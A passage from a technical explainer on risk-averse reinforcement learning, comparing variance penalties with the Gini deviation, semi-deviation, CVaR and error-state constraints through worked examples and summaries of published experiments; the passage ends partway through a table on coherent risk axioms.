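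In return, Liu and colleagues could show how fast the method converges. Their bound on the average squared gradient shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so halving this bound takes four times as many runs. The result applies to a policy picked at random from those visited during training. A small gradient shows only that small changes to the policy would barely affect the objective, so a better policy may still exist.

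They compared the method with that of Tamar and colleagues on three small problems. In the portfolio problem, it reached a mean of 29.75 with a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 28.58 and 0.86 for the older method. In a problem about when to accept a changing price, the older method had a slightly smaller standard deviation, but its average cost was nearly twice as high. The new method's mean in the portfolio problem was also higher than the 29.17 reached by an ordinary policy gradient method that ignored variance. Because the ordinary method maximised only the mean, it would have done at least as well if it had found its best policy. Some of the improvement must therefore come from easier optimisation rather than better treatment of risk.

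Neither approach removes the square of the return, which Luo and colleagues blame for unstable updates. For the coin-tossing robot, a bad trip on route B happens in one run in 20, yet it contributes 41 of the 56 units in the gradient of V. A batch of ten runs has a 60% chance of containing no such trip. The problem gets worse in long tasks, because a run of 1,000 steps with a reward of about 1 per step has a squared return of about a million.

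### Penalising the spread of single rewards

Many researchers therefore penalise the per-step reward variance instead of V. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, call it "reward volatility" and define it for discounted tasks as the average squared distance of single rewards from their mean, where a reward t steps into the run has a weight proportional to γᵗ. Their motivation came partly from finance, where a trading desk has to answer for its profit and loss every day, while a long-term investor may care only about the total at the end of the year.

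They also proved that the substitute limits the original:

V ≤ (per-step reward variance) / (1 − γ)²

Reducing the right-hand side therefore forces V down too. But V can be low even when the per-step variance is high, just as a share price can swing all day and close where it opened. The bound can also be very loose. With γ = 0.99 the divisor is 0.0001, so a per-step variance of 1 guarantees only that V is at most 10,000. If the rewards at different steps are independent, V is about 50. The bound is exact when a single draw at the start fixes every reward in the run, so that good or bad luck never evens out.

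Squared deviations of single rewards have the advantage of adding up along a run just as rewards do. They therefore obey an ordinary linear Bellman equation (the step-by-step equation behind dynamic programming), without terms for how rewards at different steps vary together. This let Bisi and colleagues adapt trust-region optimisation, a popular method that limits how far each update may move the policy. In its idealised form, no update makes the objective worse. An unbiased estimate from samples now takes three separate sets of runs, but Bisi and colleagues use one set and accept a bias that disappears as the number of runs grows.

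In their version of the portfolio problem, penalising the variance of per-step rewards produced almost the same combinations of mean and variance of return as the algorithm of Tamar and colleagues. They also trained agents to trade the S&P 500 index on daily prices from the 1980s to 2019. Their trust-region method achieved better combinations of return and per-step variance than an ordinary algorithm whose rewards were exponentially transformed to discourage risk.

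One obstacle still prevented designers from using standard software unchanged. The penalised reward is r − λ(r − mean)², and the mean depends on the policy, so the reward function shifts whenever the agent learns something. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, removed it by applying Fenchel duality to single rewards. They alternate two steps:

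1. Set y to the average reward of the current policy.
2. Replace every reward r by r − λr² + 2λry, and improve the policy with any ordinary algorithm.

While y is fixed, the second step is a normal reinforcement learning task. The algorithm that solves it doesn't have to account for risk, and it can reuse stored experience from earlier policies, which the methods based on W² could not easily do. If the second step finds the best policy for the new rewards, the true objective never gets worse from one round to the next.

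Zhang and colleagues combined their method with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and tested it on eight simulated robots with a little random noise in every action. Even after extensive tuning, the three earlier methods that penalised the variance of the whole return learned almost nothing, except for one that did reasonably well on one task. Both methods based on single rewards learned usable policies.

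Zhang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary TD3 on eight tasks, scoring each agent by the mean of its returns minus their variance. Their method won on six. On the Hopper robot, it cut the variance by 71% and the mean by only 3%. On HalfCheetah it cut the variance by 98% but also cut the mean by 44%, and on Ant and Walker2d the mean fell by more than half. Such losses barely affect the score, because when returns are large their variance is far larger than their mean. In five of the six wins, the percentage gain in the score is within a point of the percentage fall in variance. Whether an owner would want a robot that runs about half as far, but very consistently, depends on the job.

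### When a certain return counts as risky

Suppose an agent can collect rewards that alternate between 0 and 2, or a steady 0.9 at every step. Over 100 steps, the first option is certain to return 100 and the second 90. But the alternating rewards have a per-step variance of 1, so with λ = 0.2 they score 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 per step. The agent therefore takes the steady 0.9 and gives up a tenth of its return, even though neither option carries any risk.

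Bisi and colleagues see this sensitivity as an advantage. They describe a process with no randomness in which one path leads through a reward of −10 and another has much smaller swings. A penalty on V is the same for both paths, while a penalty on single rewards can favour the smoother one. Favouring the smoother path makes sense for a trading desk with daily loss limits.

Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo are less satisfied with the per-step penalty in *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), although one of them co-wrote the paper by Bisi and colleagues. They report that the penalty has worked well for hedging, but they see this as something of an accident, because good hedging policies tend to produce even results anyway. In their view, a path of rewards known in advance should not count as risky,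 whatever its shape. A trader who has to sell a very large holding, for example, moves the price against the part not yet sold, so the expected losses are largest at the beginning. The penalty would push the agent to even out these losses for no good reason.

One remedy is to give each time step its own mean and penalise only deviations from that mean. The fixed sequence of rewards 0, 2, 0, 2 then has a penalty of zero. The new penalty is never larger than the old one, and it still gives an upper bound on V for runs of fixed length. The bound fails if the length is random. For example, a reward of 1 at every step until a random stop has no penalty, although the total is uncertain.

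The new penalty also counts variation that cancels out across rewards. In the two-step example of Mannor and Tsitsiklis, the first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the agent then takes the other value, so its return is always 1. Each reward on its own still has a variance of 1/4, so the total penalty is 1/2. An agent with a large enough λ would refuse this certain gain. That may be acceptable to someone who cares about the timing of rewards, but anyone who wants a steady total has to go back to V.

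### Methods in use now

Ordinary algorithms can handle V too, if the designer changes the task. Cacciamani and colleagues note that, in principle, the designer can find the efficient combinations of mean and variance by giving the agent a single payoff of W − β′W² at the end of each run, for various values of β′. The objective is then an average over runs, with no squared mean in it. This does not help the robot with a cap of 100, because at β′ = 1/70 both routes and every mixture of them score the same, and at any other value one of the pure routes scores highest. The agent also receives no payoff until the run ends, which makes learning slow. Cacciamani and colleagues cite tests on hedging in which, with the whole payoff at the end, only direct policy search gave satisfactory results.

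Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, solve the second problem by spreading the square over the steps. If the running total is y and the next amount is c, the square of the total grows by

(y + c)² − y² = c² + 2yc

Once the state includes the running total, the square of the final total can be written as a sum of per-step contributions, and standard algorithms can estimate its average. For example, if the amounts are 3 and then 4, the first step contributes 3² = 9 and the second contributes 4² + 2 × 3 × 4 = 40, which add up to 49, the square of 7. With discounting, the state must also include the current discount.

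They use this to enforce a constraint on costs, which they keep separate from rewards. The designer chooses a limit on the total cost and a small probability ε of exceeding it. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance, guarantees that the agent meets this requirement if

mean cost + √(1/ε − 1) × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

The weight in the mean-variance constraint therefore depends on ε, the permitted chance of exceeding the limit. It is 3 for ε = 0.1 and about 10 for ε = 0.01. The Canary algorithm applies the constraint at every update within a trust region. If no permitted update satisfies it, the algorithm temporarily stops optimizing reward and first brings the mean cost under the limit, then reduces the spread. In three simulated environments, Canary reliably kept the chance of exceeding the limit below ε, while methods that count violations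 directly or constrain CVaR did not. Violations are rare when ε is small, so estimates based on them are unstable, whereas every run contributes to estimates of the mean and variance.

*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) uses variance mainly to protect the learning process. It trains agents from stored data alone and relies on long stretches of recorded rewards, so learning works poorly when the sum of those rewards is very noisy. Its critic assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of possible returns, and the algorithm replaces the mean of this distribution with a lower value when the distribution is spread out. This does not require the gradient of V. Panda and colleagues argue that the simpler variance penalty usually needs less data than a critic of this kind if the designer wants only one cautious policy with one transparent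 setting for risk, while a full distribution is more useful for later analysis.

There is little public evidence of which methods companies use. Cacciamani and colleagues, who work with per-step penalties, give the clearest account from practitioners. Luo and colleagues observe that most research on risk-averse agents now concentrates on CVaR and similar measures.

Canary's guarantee is conservative because it has to hold for the worst distribution with a given mean and variance. Route B is such a distribution. Its mean and standard deviation are both 15, so a return of −30 is three standard deviations below the mean, and it occurs with probability 0.1, the most that Cantelli's inequality allows. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, a result that bad would occur about once in 740 trips, but the constraint would treat both cases alike.

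## When does low variance mislead, and do other measures of spread do better?

Two options can have the same mean and variance and still differ greatly in how often they end in a heavy loss. Variance also counts better-than-average outcomes as risk and can lead an agent to throw reward away, and how much it counts against the mean depends on the scale of the rewards. Other measures of variability avoid some of these faults, and several are also easier to learn from.

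### Good luck counts as risk

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain 0 and an even chance of 0 or 10. The gamble cannot leave the agent worse off. But its mean J is 5 and its variance V is 25, so an agent that maximises J − λV with λ = 1 scores the gamble at 5 − 25 = −20 and takes the certain 0. The agent makes the same choice for any λ above 0.2. Lowering λ only moves the problem to larger prizes, because an even chance of 0 or x scores below zero whenever x is greater than 2/λ.

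A cap on V has a similar effect. If V must be at most 16, the agent can accept the free gamble only 40% of the time. Using the standard deviation instead helps with this gamble but not with gambles at longer odds. With c = 0.5, an agent that maximises J − c√V declines a free ticket with a 10% chance of winning 10, because the ticket has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. Insurers have the same problem when they set a premium by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected claim. Mohammed (2026) notes in *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?* that this rule may set a higher premium for one risk than for another, even if the first risk's claims are never larger.

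Economists would say that the gamble stochastically dominates the certain 0. In first-order dominance, one option is at least as likely as the other to reach any given level of return. Second-order dominance is a weaker condition. It holds when everyone who prefers more to less and dislikes risk would find one option at least as good as the other. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *From Stochastic Dominance to Mean-Risk Models*, point out that choices based on mean and variance are in general not consistent with stochastic dominance. They also explain that mean-risk models appeal because they give a person two clear criteria to trade off, a mean and a risk score, while dominance rests on axioms about risk-averse preferences but gives no convenient way to compute a choice.

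### Throwing reward away

In the two-step example of Mannor and Tsitsiklis, an agent that must have zero variance declines the second reward after winning the first reward of 1 in a coin toss. An agent that maximises J − λV with λ above 2 does the same. An agent that always takes the second reward gets a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. The agents that decline it after a win always get 1, so they do worse after a win and no better after a loss. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that after unexpectedly large early rewards, a decision maker may even seek out losses to keep the variance small.

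The plan is also inconsistent over time. Once the agent has won the first reward, no uncertainty remains, so an agent that made a new plan at that point would take the second reward too. With a cap of zero on the variance, the result depends on how the agent treats its own later choices:

- An agent that sticks to its first plan always gets 1.
- An agent that makes a new plan at every step accepts the coin toss and then always takes the second reward. It averages 1.5, but its variance of 0.25 breaks the cap.
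- An agent that foresees its own change of plan rejects the coin toss at the start and gets 0.

Methods that optimise V over whole runs in effect produce an agent of the first kind. A designer who uses such a method should expect the agent to turn down free reward now and then, and should not mistake this for a bug.

### Rare disasters

One gamble pays 1 or −1 at even odds. Another pays −10 with probability 1/101 and 0.1 otherwise. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as does a third that loses 1,000 about once in a million tries and otherwise gains 0.001. A constraint on only the mean and variance therefore either allows all three or rules out all three. Reversing the signs in the second gamble turns its rare disaster into a rare windfall, but its mean and variance stay the same.

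The problem is worse in practice because the agent has to estimate the variance from samples. A batch of 50 runs of the second gamble has a 61% chance of containing no loss. All 50 outcomes would then be identical gains, and the agent would estimate the variance as zero.

### The scale of the rewards

With λ = 0.02, the delivery robot chooses route B, which scores 15 − 4.5 = 10.5 against 10 for route A. If the owner doubles every reward, J doubles but V quadruples, so route B scores 30 − 18 = 12 and route A scores 20. The robot then switches to route A, although the routes have not changed.

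*An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem in a small maze. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1. The shortest path to the goal crosses a cell whose reward is −15, −1 or 13, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. That cell's reward also averages −1, so an agent that maximises J takes the short path. A slightly longer path avoids the cell and has no variance. When the goal was worth 20, a policy gradient method that penalised V learned the longer path well. When the goal was worth 40, the longer path still had no variance, but this method did worse, and so did the method of Tamar and colleagues and the one by Xie, Liu and colleagues that applies Fenchel duality to the whole return.

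This failure comes from the estimates, not from variance itself. A larger prize at the goal does not change how much the returns of successful runs differ, but the methods square the raw return, and that square grows with the prize. If W is a run's return and z is its score, the average of (W − J)² × z is also the gradient of V, so a designer could avoid much of this problem by subtracting a separate estimate of J from each return before squaring it. For the coin-tossing robot, this average is 56.25, as before.

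The method of Zhang and colleagues, which penalises per-step reward variance, failed for a different reason. Its modified rewards, r − λr² + 2λry, can turn a large reward into a penalty. With λ = 0.2 and an untrained agent, a goal worth 20 becomes a penalty of about 61, and one worth 40 a penalty of about 281. An agent that wanders until the 100-step time limit loses about 95, so reaching the goal is still the best choice when it is worth 20 but not when it is worth 40.

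### Where variance is the right measure

Variance is still useful because it is familiar and a designer can estimate it from two running averages, one of the return and one of its square. The exact algorithms of Mannor and Tsitsiklis also depend on the average of W² being linear in the probabilities, a property the other measures in this section do not have in the same form. *On the efficiency of Gini's mean difference* (2014), which argues for a rival measure, still describes the standard deviation as the most popular measure of variability "with good cause".

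Variance is also close to the measure some designers want. A manufacturer that needs its coated components to be alike has reason to treat too thick a layer as a defect, just like one that is too thin. A controller that applies a thin second coat after a thick first one is doing what the manufacturer wants, although it is "throwing reward away" in the same sense as the agent in the two-step example.

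Whether variance misleads also depends on the shape of the distribution. If the returns of every available policy are normally distributed, the mean and variance fully describe them, and a penalty on variance never favours a dominated policy. Returns are often roughly normal when they sum many small, independent rewards, but not when they depend on one rare event.

### Four other measures of variability

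The main alternatives to variance either are less sensitive to extreme values or count only bad outcomes. As before, W is the return of a run, and W′ is the return of a second, independent run of the same policy.

- The Gini deviation is half the average gap between W and W′. (The variance is half the average *squared* gap.)
- The mean deviation is the average distance between W and J.
- The semi-deviation is the square root of the average squared shortfall below J. Runs that return more than J count as having no shortfall.
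- The CVaR deviation is J minus CVaR, so it measures how far the average of the worst cases lies below the overall average.

On route B, two trips have different returns with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and those returns differ by 50. The average gap is therefore 9, and the Gini deviation is half of that, 4.5. The mean deviation is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 45 = 9. Only bad trips fall short of J, so the semi-deviation is the square root of 0.1 × 45², about 14.2. Half of the worst fifth of trips return −30 and the other half return 20, so their average, the CVaR, is −5 and the CVaR deviation is 20.

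Like the standard deviation, all four measures double when the rewards double, so their weights do not depend on the units of reward.

Whether they avoid penalising good luck depends on the weight. For the Gini deviation, the argument rests on a simple identity. The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them. Averaging over pairs of runs gives

J − Gini deviation = average of the smaller of W and W′

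On route B, both trips go well with probability 0.81, so the right-hand side is 0.81 × 20 − 0.19 × 30 = 10.5, which equals 15 − 4.5. For the free gamble between 0 and 10, the smaller of two draws is 10 a quarter of the time, so the gamble scores 2.5 and beats the certain 0. If one option is at least as likely as another to reach every level of return, then the smaller of two draws from it is also at least as likely to reach every level as the smaller of two draws from the other. An agent that maximises J minus the Gini deviation therefore never picks a dominated option over the one that dominates it, and it also takes the second reward in the two-step example. Schechtman, Yitzhaki and Eubank, in *A test for second order stochastic dominance*, base their statistical test on the same quantity.

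If the designer gives the Gini deviation a weight between 0 and 1, the objective is a mixture of J and the average of the smaller of two independent draws, and the guarantee still holds. Mohammed states the corresponding limit for insurance premiums, where the rule also respects second-order dominance. The guarantee fails when the weight is above 1. For example, with a weight of 1.4, an agent declines a free ticket with a 25% chance of winning 10, because the penalty of 2.625 exceeds the mean of 2.5.

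Similar limits apply to the other measures. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 2001) shows that the semi-deviation is safe at weights up to 1, the weight on the mean. The limit for the mean deviation is a half, because J minus half the mean deviation is the average return after capping every run at J, which also cannot fall when the options improve. J minus the CVaR deviation is CVaR, so the weight on the CVaR deviation can also go up to 1.

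The next table gives each measure for route B and the two equal-variance gambles, along with the largest weight that never favours a dominated option.

| Measure | Route B | 1 or −1 | −10 or 0.1 | Largest safe weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 225 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Standard deviation | 15 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Gini deviation | 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Mean deviation | 9 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
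| Semi-deviation | 14.2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1 |
| CVaR deviation, worst 20% | 20 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| CVaR deviation, worst 1% | 45 | 1 | 9.90 | 1 |

### Rare disasters again

The two gambles show a serious weakness of the Gini deviation. The coin flip and the rare loss of 10 have the same variance, but the Gini deviation of the rare loss is only a fifth of the coin flip's, and the same is true of the mean deviation. For the gamble that loses 1,000 once in a million tries, the Gini deviation is 0.001, although the variance is still 1. A designer who switches from variance to the Gini deviation to avoid penalizing good luck can therefore end up with an agent that is less careful about catastrophes.

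Mohammed proves a general result that supports the same conclusion. The standard deviation is larger than twice the Gini deviation when either tail of the distribution is heavy in a precise sense, and smaller when both tails are light. The exponential distribution lies on the boundary. So the Gini deviation gives less weight than the standard deviation does to spread from a heavy tail.

The standard deviation is always at least √3 times the Gini deviation (Glasser's inequality), with equality for a uniform distribution. Luo and colleagues' 2023 paper and their 2025 comparison both print the inequality with the variance in place of the standard deviation, which cannot be right. For an even chance of 0 or 1, the variance and the Gini deviation are both 0.25, but the printed inequality would require the variance to be at least 0.43. Under the correct inequality, a cap on the standard deviation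 also caps the Gini deviation, but a low Gini deviation puts no upper limit on the standard deviation.

Han, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Higher-order Gini indices*, found the same insensitivity to extremes in wealth data. Since 2010, the Gini coefficient (the Gini deviation divided by the mean) has been about the same for China as for Canada and the United Kingdom, although the richest 1% hold a larger share in China. They address this by drawing n people at random instead of two, taking the gap between the richest and the poorest, and dividing by n. Larger groups are more likely to include someone very rich or very poor. For the two gambles, the rare loss of 10 is more variable than the coin flip by this measure only when n is at least 23.

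The rare loss is somewhat riskier than the coin flip when measured by semi-deviation. It can be far riskier when measured by CVaR deviation, but only if the designer averages over a small enough fraction of the worst cases. In the worst fifth, most cases are gains of 0.1, which dilute the loss. In the worst 1%, nearly all are losses of 10. The designer therefore has to decide in advance how rare a disaster the agent should take into account.

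These measures agree in some cases. Suppose two options have the same mean, but one is more spread out in the strict sense that every risk-averse person would avoid it. Luo and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that neither the variance nor the Gini deviation of that option can be lower than the other's. The two gambles in the table are not related in this way, so the measures can disagree about which is more variable.

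### Plans still change

Replacing variance with the Gini deviation does not make the agent's plans consistent over time. Suppose a coin toss either gives the agent 10 and ends the run, or leaves it with a choice between a certain 3 and an even chance of 0 or 10. The agent maximises its expected return J minus the Gini deviation, which together equal the average of the smaller of two independent draws of the return. Before the toss, planning to gamble scores 5.625 and planning to take the 3 scores 4.75, so the agent plans to gamble. If it then reaches the choice, the gamble scores only 2.5, so it takes the 3 instead.

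Before the toss, a plan to gamble gives a 3/4 chance of 10, and two draws are both 10 with probability 9/16, so the plan scores 5.625. A plan to take the certain 3 scores 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.75, so the agent plans to gamble. But if it loses the toss and plans again, the gamble scores 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which is worse than the certain 3. The gamble scored higher before the toss because the agent could still win the toss. CVaR has a similar difficulty. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) notes that the best policy for CVaR generally depends on the history of the run.

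The Gini deviation also shares a limitation with penalised variance. Han and colleagues note that a mixture of two distributions has a Gini deviation at least as large as the weighted average of theirs. An agent that maximises J minus a multiple of the Gini deviation therefore gains nothing by choosing between the two routes at random, whatever the multiple.

### How the measures perform in training

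A measure that is attractive in theory may still be hard to learn from. The gradient of the Gini deviation is the average of |W − W′| × z, where z is the score of the first run. Each run in a batch can serve as W while all the others serve as W′, so one batch is enough to estimate the gradient without double sampling. The estimate in the 2023 paper was biased, and Luo and colleagues replaced it with an unbiased one in 2025.

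The Gini deviation avoids squared returns, but it does not make rare events more common. For the coin-tossing robot, the gradient of the Gini deviation is 1.125. Bad trips on route B occur in only one run in 20, but they account for 1.06 of this gradient because the contributions of the other runs almost cancel out. A small batch without a bad trip would still give a misleading estimate of the gradient.

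In 2023, Luo and colleagues tested the Gini deviation against four methods based on variance. Besides the maze, they used LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft receives a reward of 100 for coming to rest on the ground. They added noise with a standard deviation of 90 to the reward for landing on the right. None of the variance-based methods learned to land reliably. The Gini method achieved returns comparable to an ordinary policy gradient method and landed on the left more often.

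They also modified three simulated robots so that the reward became noisy in one region. The method of Zhang and colleagues did well there too, because it penalizes the spread of single rewards, which discourages an agent from entering a noisy region. But in two further tasks the noise shrank as the robot moved forward, so reducing it meant travelling as far as possible. Only the Gini method clearly learned to do this.

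Luo and colleagues went on to compare nine measures in the same framework, in which the agent maximises J minus a weighted measure of variability. Besides variance, the standard deviation and the four alternatives already described, they tested three more:

- The semi-variance is the square of the semi-deviation.
- The mean-median deviation is the average distance between the return and its median.
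- The inter-quantile range, as they set it, is the distance between the levels that 10% and 90% of returns stay below.

In the new version of the maze, the reward in the risky cell followed one of four distributions, each meant to have a mean of −1. One was normal with a standard deviation of 20, one was uniform between −25 and 23, and one was a Pareto distribution with a long tail of losses. The fourth usually gave between −2 and 0, with occasional outliers near −56 and 55. The printed probabilities for the fourth distribution add up to 1.05, but changing the probability of the usual range from 0.95 to 0.9 would make them add up to 1 and give a mean of −1. The agent collected 50 runs before each update, and the results are averages over ten repetitions.

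Variance and semi-variance did not reliably produce the cautious path under any of the four distributions. The other seven measures all produced it, but not equally well. The standard deviation worked well with the normal noise and the outliers, and worse with the Pareto and uniform noise. The mean-median deviation and the inter-quantile range worked poorly with the uniform noise and the outliers. The outliers were a problem for the inter-quantile range because each of the two groups had a probability of 5%, so both lay outside the part of the distribution that the range covers.

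Luo and colleagues then used neural networks. In LunarLander, landing on the right adds noise with a standard deviation of 100. In InvertedPendulum, a cart balances a pole, and the reward becomes noisy when the cart moves too far to the right. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot earns reward for moving away from its starting point in either direction, with noise on one side. The results for the seven measures that worked in the maze were as follows.

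| Measure | LunarLander: landings on the quiet side | InvertedPendulum | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR deviation | over 80% | cautious | cautious, highest average return |
| Gini deviation | over 80% | cautious, slightly slower to learn | cautious |
| Mean deviation | over 80% | cautious | somewhat cautious |
| Semi-deviation | over 80% | cautious | somewhat cautious |
| Inter-quantile range | fewer than the four above | cautious in the end | most cautious |
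| Standard deviation | below 60% | unsteady | somewhat cautious |
| Mean-median deviation | below 60% | not clearly cautious | somewhat cautious |

In HalfCheetah, all seven measures also led to higher average returns than PPO, a standard algorithm that maximises only the average return. The penalties must therefore have made the search easier, as in the earlier portfolio problem.

Luo and colleagues attribute the failure of variance and semi-variance to noisy gradients. In the maze with normal noise, the gradients of these two measures varied far more from batch to batch than those of the other measures. The gradients of the inter-quantile range and the standard deviation were fairly noisy early in training, while those of the mean deviation and the semi-deviation had little noise. The measures also differed in how sensitive they were to the choice of weight. The CVaR deviation and the semi-deviation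 worked over the widest range of weights, followed by the Gini deviation, while the inter-quantile range was extremely sensitive. The learning rate mattered about equally for all the measures except variance and semi-variance.

The comparison may have put variance at an unnecessary disadvantage. Part of the difference in gradient noise arises because variance is measured in squared units of reward. Luo and colleagues also chose the weight in the maze from the same list for every measure, and the smallest option was 0.1. With normal noise, the variance of the risky cell is 400, so even that weight gave a penalty of 40. The Gini deviation of the same noise is about 11, so its chosen weight of 1 gave a penalty of about 11. A much smaller weight on variance, combined with subtracting an estimate of J before squaring, might have worked better.

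The weights also weaken the theoretical case for the measures that performed best. In the maze, the chosen weights were 1.0 to 1.4 for the Gini deviation, 0.8 to 0.9 for the mean deviation and 1.2 to 1.3 for the semi-deviation. Most of these exceed the limits above which the measures penalise good luck. Only the CVaR deviation, with weights of 0.6 to 0.7, stayed within its limit under all four kinds of noise. The maze offers no free gambles, so exceeding the limits did no visible harm there. In LunarLander and InvertedPendulum, the Gini deviation had a weight of 0.6, which is within its limit.

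### When the experimenters place the risk

In all of these tests, the experimenters picked a region, added noise to the reward there and counted how often the agent stayed away. This makes success easy to check, and Luo and colleagues explain that it is hard to build tasks in which anyone can recognise cautious behaviour. In some other robot tasks, similar noise made even risk-neutral learning fail, so the researchers could not tell what had gone wrong with the risk-averse methods. Luo and Delage again chose tasks in which they could verify cautious behaviour.

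But in such tasks spread and danger coincide by construction. The noise barely changes the average reward, so an agent gives up little by avoiding it, and any measure of spread that the algorithm can optimise will favour the low-noise region. The experiments are therefore good evidence about which measures are easy to optimise, but much weaker evidence about which one matches what people mean by risk. For example, none of the tasks includes a region where the only uncertainty is a possible windfall, so the results would not reveal an agent that avoids windfalls.

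The noise was also easy to find. An agent encounters it on most visits to the risky region, and in the robot tasks the agent can observe its own position. The Pareto noise in the maze comes closest to a rare disaster, but its ordinary values also vary widely, so the agent can learn to avoid the cell without seeing the worst losses. If a disaster happened once in 1,000 runs, in an otherwise perfectly steady region, it would be missing from 97% of batches of 30 runs, the batch size Luo and colleagues used in LunarLander.

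## Can the agent be made to watch its worst outcomes instead?

An owner who mainly fears the bad trip on route B can directly measure its probability, the size of its loss, or the average result of the worst tenth of trips. The last two measures still use only the distribution of the return, but the first does not use the return at all.

### Error states

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) marks some states as errors, such as a collision or an overflowing tank. It defines risk as the probability that a run ends in one of these states. The agent maximises J while keeping this probability below a cap.

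A cap of this kind is much easier to handle than a cap on variance. If the agent receives a separate, undiscounted cost of 1 when it reaches an error state, the average total cost is the probability of an error. This cost adds up along a run just as rewards do. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm maximises ξJ minus this probability. It begins with ξ = 0, which gives the safest policy and shows whether any policy can meet the cap. It then raises ξ until the probability of an error exceeds the cap.

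The algorithm searches only policies that do not randomise. If the owner counts a bad trip on route B as an error and allows a probability of 5%, the robot could choose between the routes by tossing a coin and reach a J of 12.5. The algorithm instead settles on one route, switching from A to B as ξ passes 0.02. When rewards and errors have the same discount factor, the weighting is equivalent to a fine of 1/ξ for each error, which is 50 at the switch. Geibel and Wysotzki object to simply choosing a fine because the designer does not know what probability of error will result.

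Their main experiment shows how risk measures based on the return can miss a danger. A controller sets the outflow of a tank in a chemical plant for 16 steps. It loses reward when the outflow differs from 0.8, and the tank's level has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. A controller that always chooses 0.8 gets the best possible return every time, so its return has zero variance and its worst case is as good as its best. But it ignores the level. With average inflows, the level would climb to 0.74 after four steps, so a little extra inflow would break the limit. Even a very risk-averse measure computed from this return would not detect the problem. When Geibel and Wysotzki allowed a 10% chance of breaking the limits, their controller had an average squared deviation in outflow of 0.02, compared with 0.048 for an earlier analytical method.

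The agent has to learn the probability of an error from experience. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that it must therefore repeatedly visit error states, such as car collisions, helicopter crashes or bankruptcies. That is acceptable in a simulator, but it means this measure protects the people around a finished policy better than those around an agent in training.

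### From value at risk to CVaR

Value at risk (VaR) is the return that separates a chosen fraction of runs, the worst ones, from the rest. For route B it is −30 at the 5% level and 20 at the 20% level, because bad trips make up only half of the worst fifth. At exactly 10%, any number from −30 to 20 fits this definition. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) defines VaR as the lowest such number, while Luo and Delage define it as the highest.

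A floor on VaR is a chance constraint, which requires a condition to hold with at least a given probability. For example, a 5% VaR of at least zero means that at most 5% of runs lose money. Neither VaR nor a chance constraint depends on how bad the excluded runs are. At the 20% level, route B has a better VaR than route A, 20 compared with 10, and this would still be true if the bad trip lost 30 million. Luo and Delage therefore warn that maximising a single VaR may not prevent catastrophes.

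The owner could instead set a target return and average the shortfall below it. With a target of 10, route B falls short by 40 in one trip in ten, so its average shortfall is 4 and its average squared shortfall is 160. In finance, such averages are called lower partial moments. A designer can subtract any positive multiple of one from J without penalising good luck, because a higher return always gives a run a higher score. The semi-deviation needed a limit on its weight because it measures shortfall from J, which rises when good outcomes improve. The objective is also a plain average of the runs' scores, so estimating its gradient doesn't require double sampling. But the target is difficult to choose, and if it is set at −30, route B has no shortfall.

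CVaR avoids a fixed target by averaging VaR over all levels from zero up to a chosen level α. For route B at 10%, every VaR in the average is −30, so CVaR is −30. At 20% it is −5, as in the previous section. Route A has a CVaR of 10 at every level. Many papers describe CVaR as the average of all returns at or below VaR, but that is right only for continuous distributions. For route B at 20%, that description would give 15, because VaR is 20 and every return is at or below it.

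When α is at least 0.1, the CVaR of route B is 20 − 5/α. This exceeds 10 only when α is above a half, so a robot that judges routes by any smaller fraction of its worst trips takes route A. CVaR approaches J as α approaches 1, and the worst case as α approaches 0. The worst case is often too blunt to use. In a small grid world that Geibel and Wysotzki also tested, the agent can slip at random, so every policy has the same worst case.

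CVaR is closely related to the average shortfall:

CVaR = the largest value of y − (average shortfall below y) / α over all targets y

For route B at 20%, a target of 10 gives 10 − 4/0.2 = −10, and a target of 20 gives 20 − 5/0.2 = −5, the largest value any target gives. The best target is always a VaR at level α. Several learning algorithms rely on this formula because, for a fixed target y, the agent faces an ordinary problem without a risk measure.

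### Four axioms

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and calls a measure coherent if it has all four. Here a higher number means more risk, so the risk measure is CVaR with its sign reversed.

- **Monotonicity:** if one option never returns less than another, whatever happens, it is not riskier.
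- **Translation:** adding a certain amount to every return lowers the risk by that amount, as the definition of a risk measure already requires.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every return doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two positions held together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Translation makes sense if risk is an amount of money. Foellmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, describe risk as the amount that must be added to a position to make it acceptable. An owner who never wants to lose money on route B would have to set aside 30.

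| Risk proxy | Monotonicity | Translation | Homogeneity | Subadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Standard deviation | fails | fails | holds | holds |
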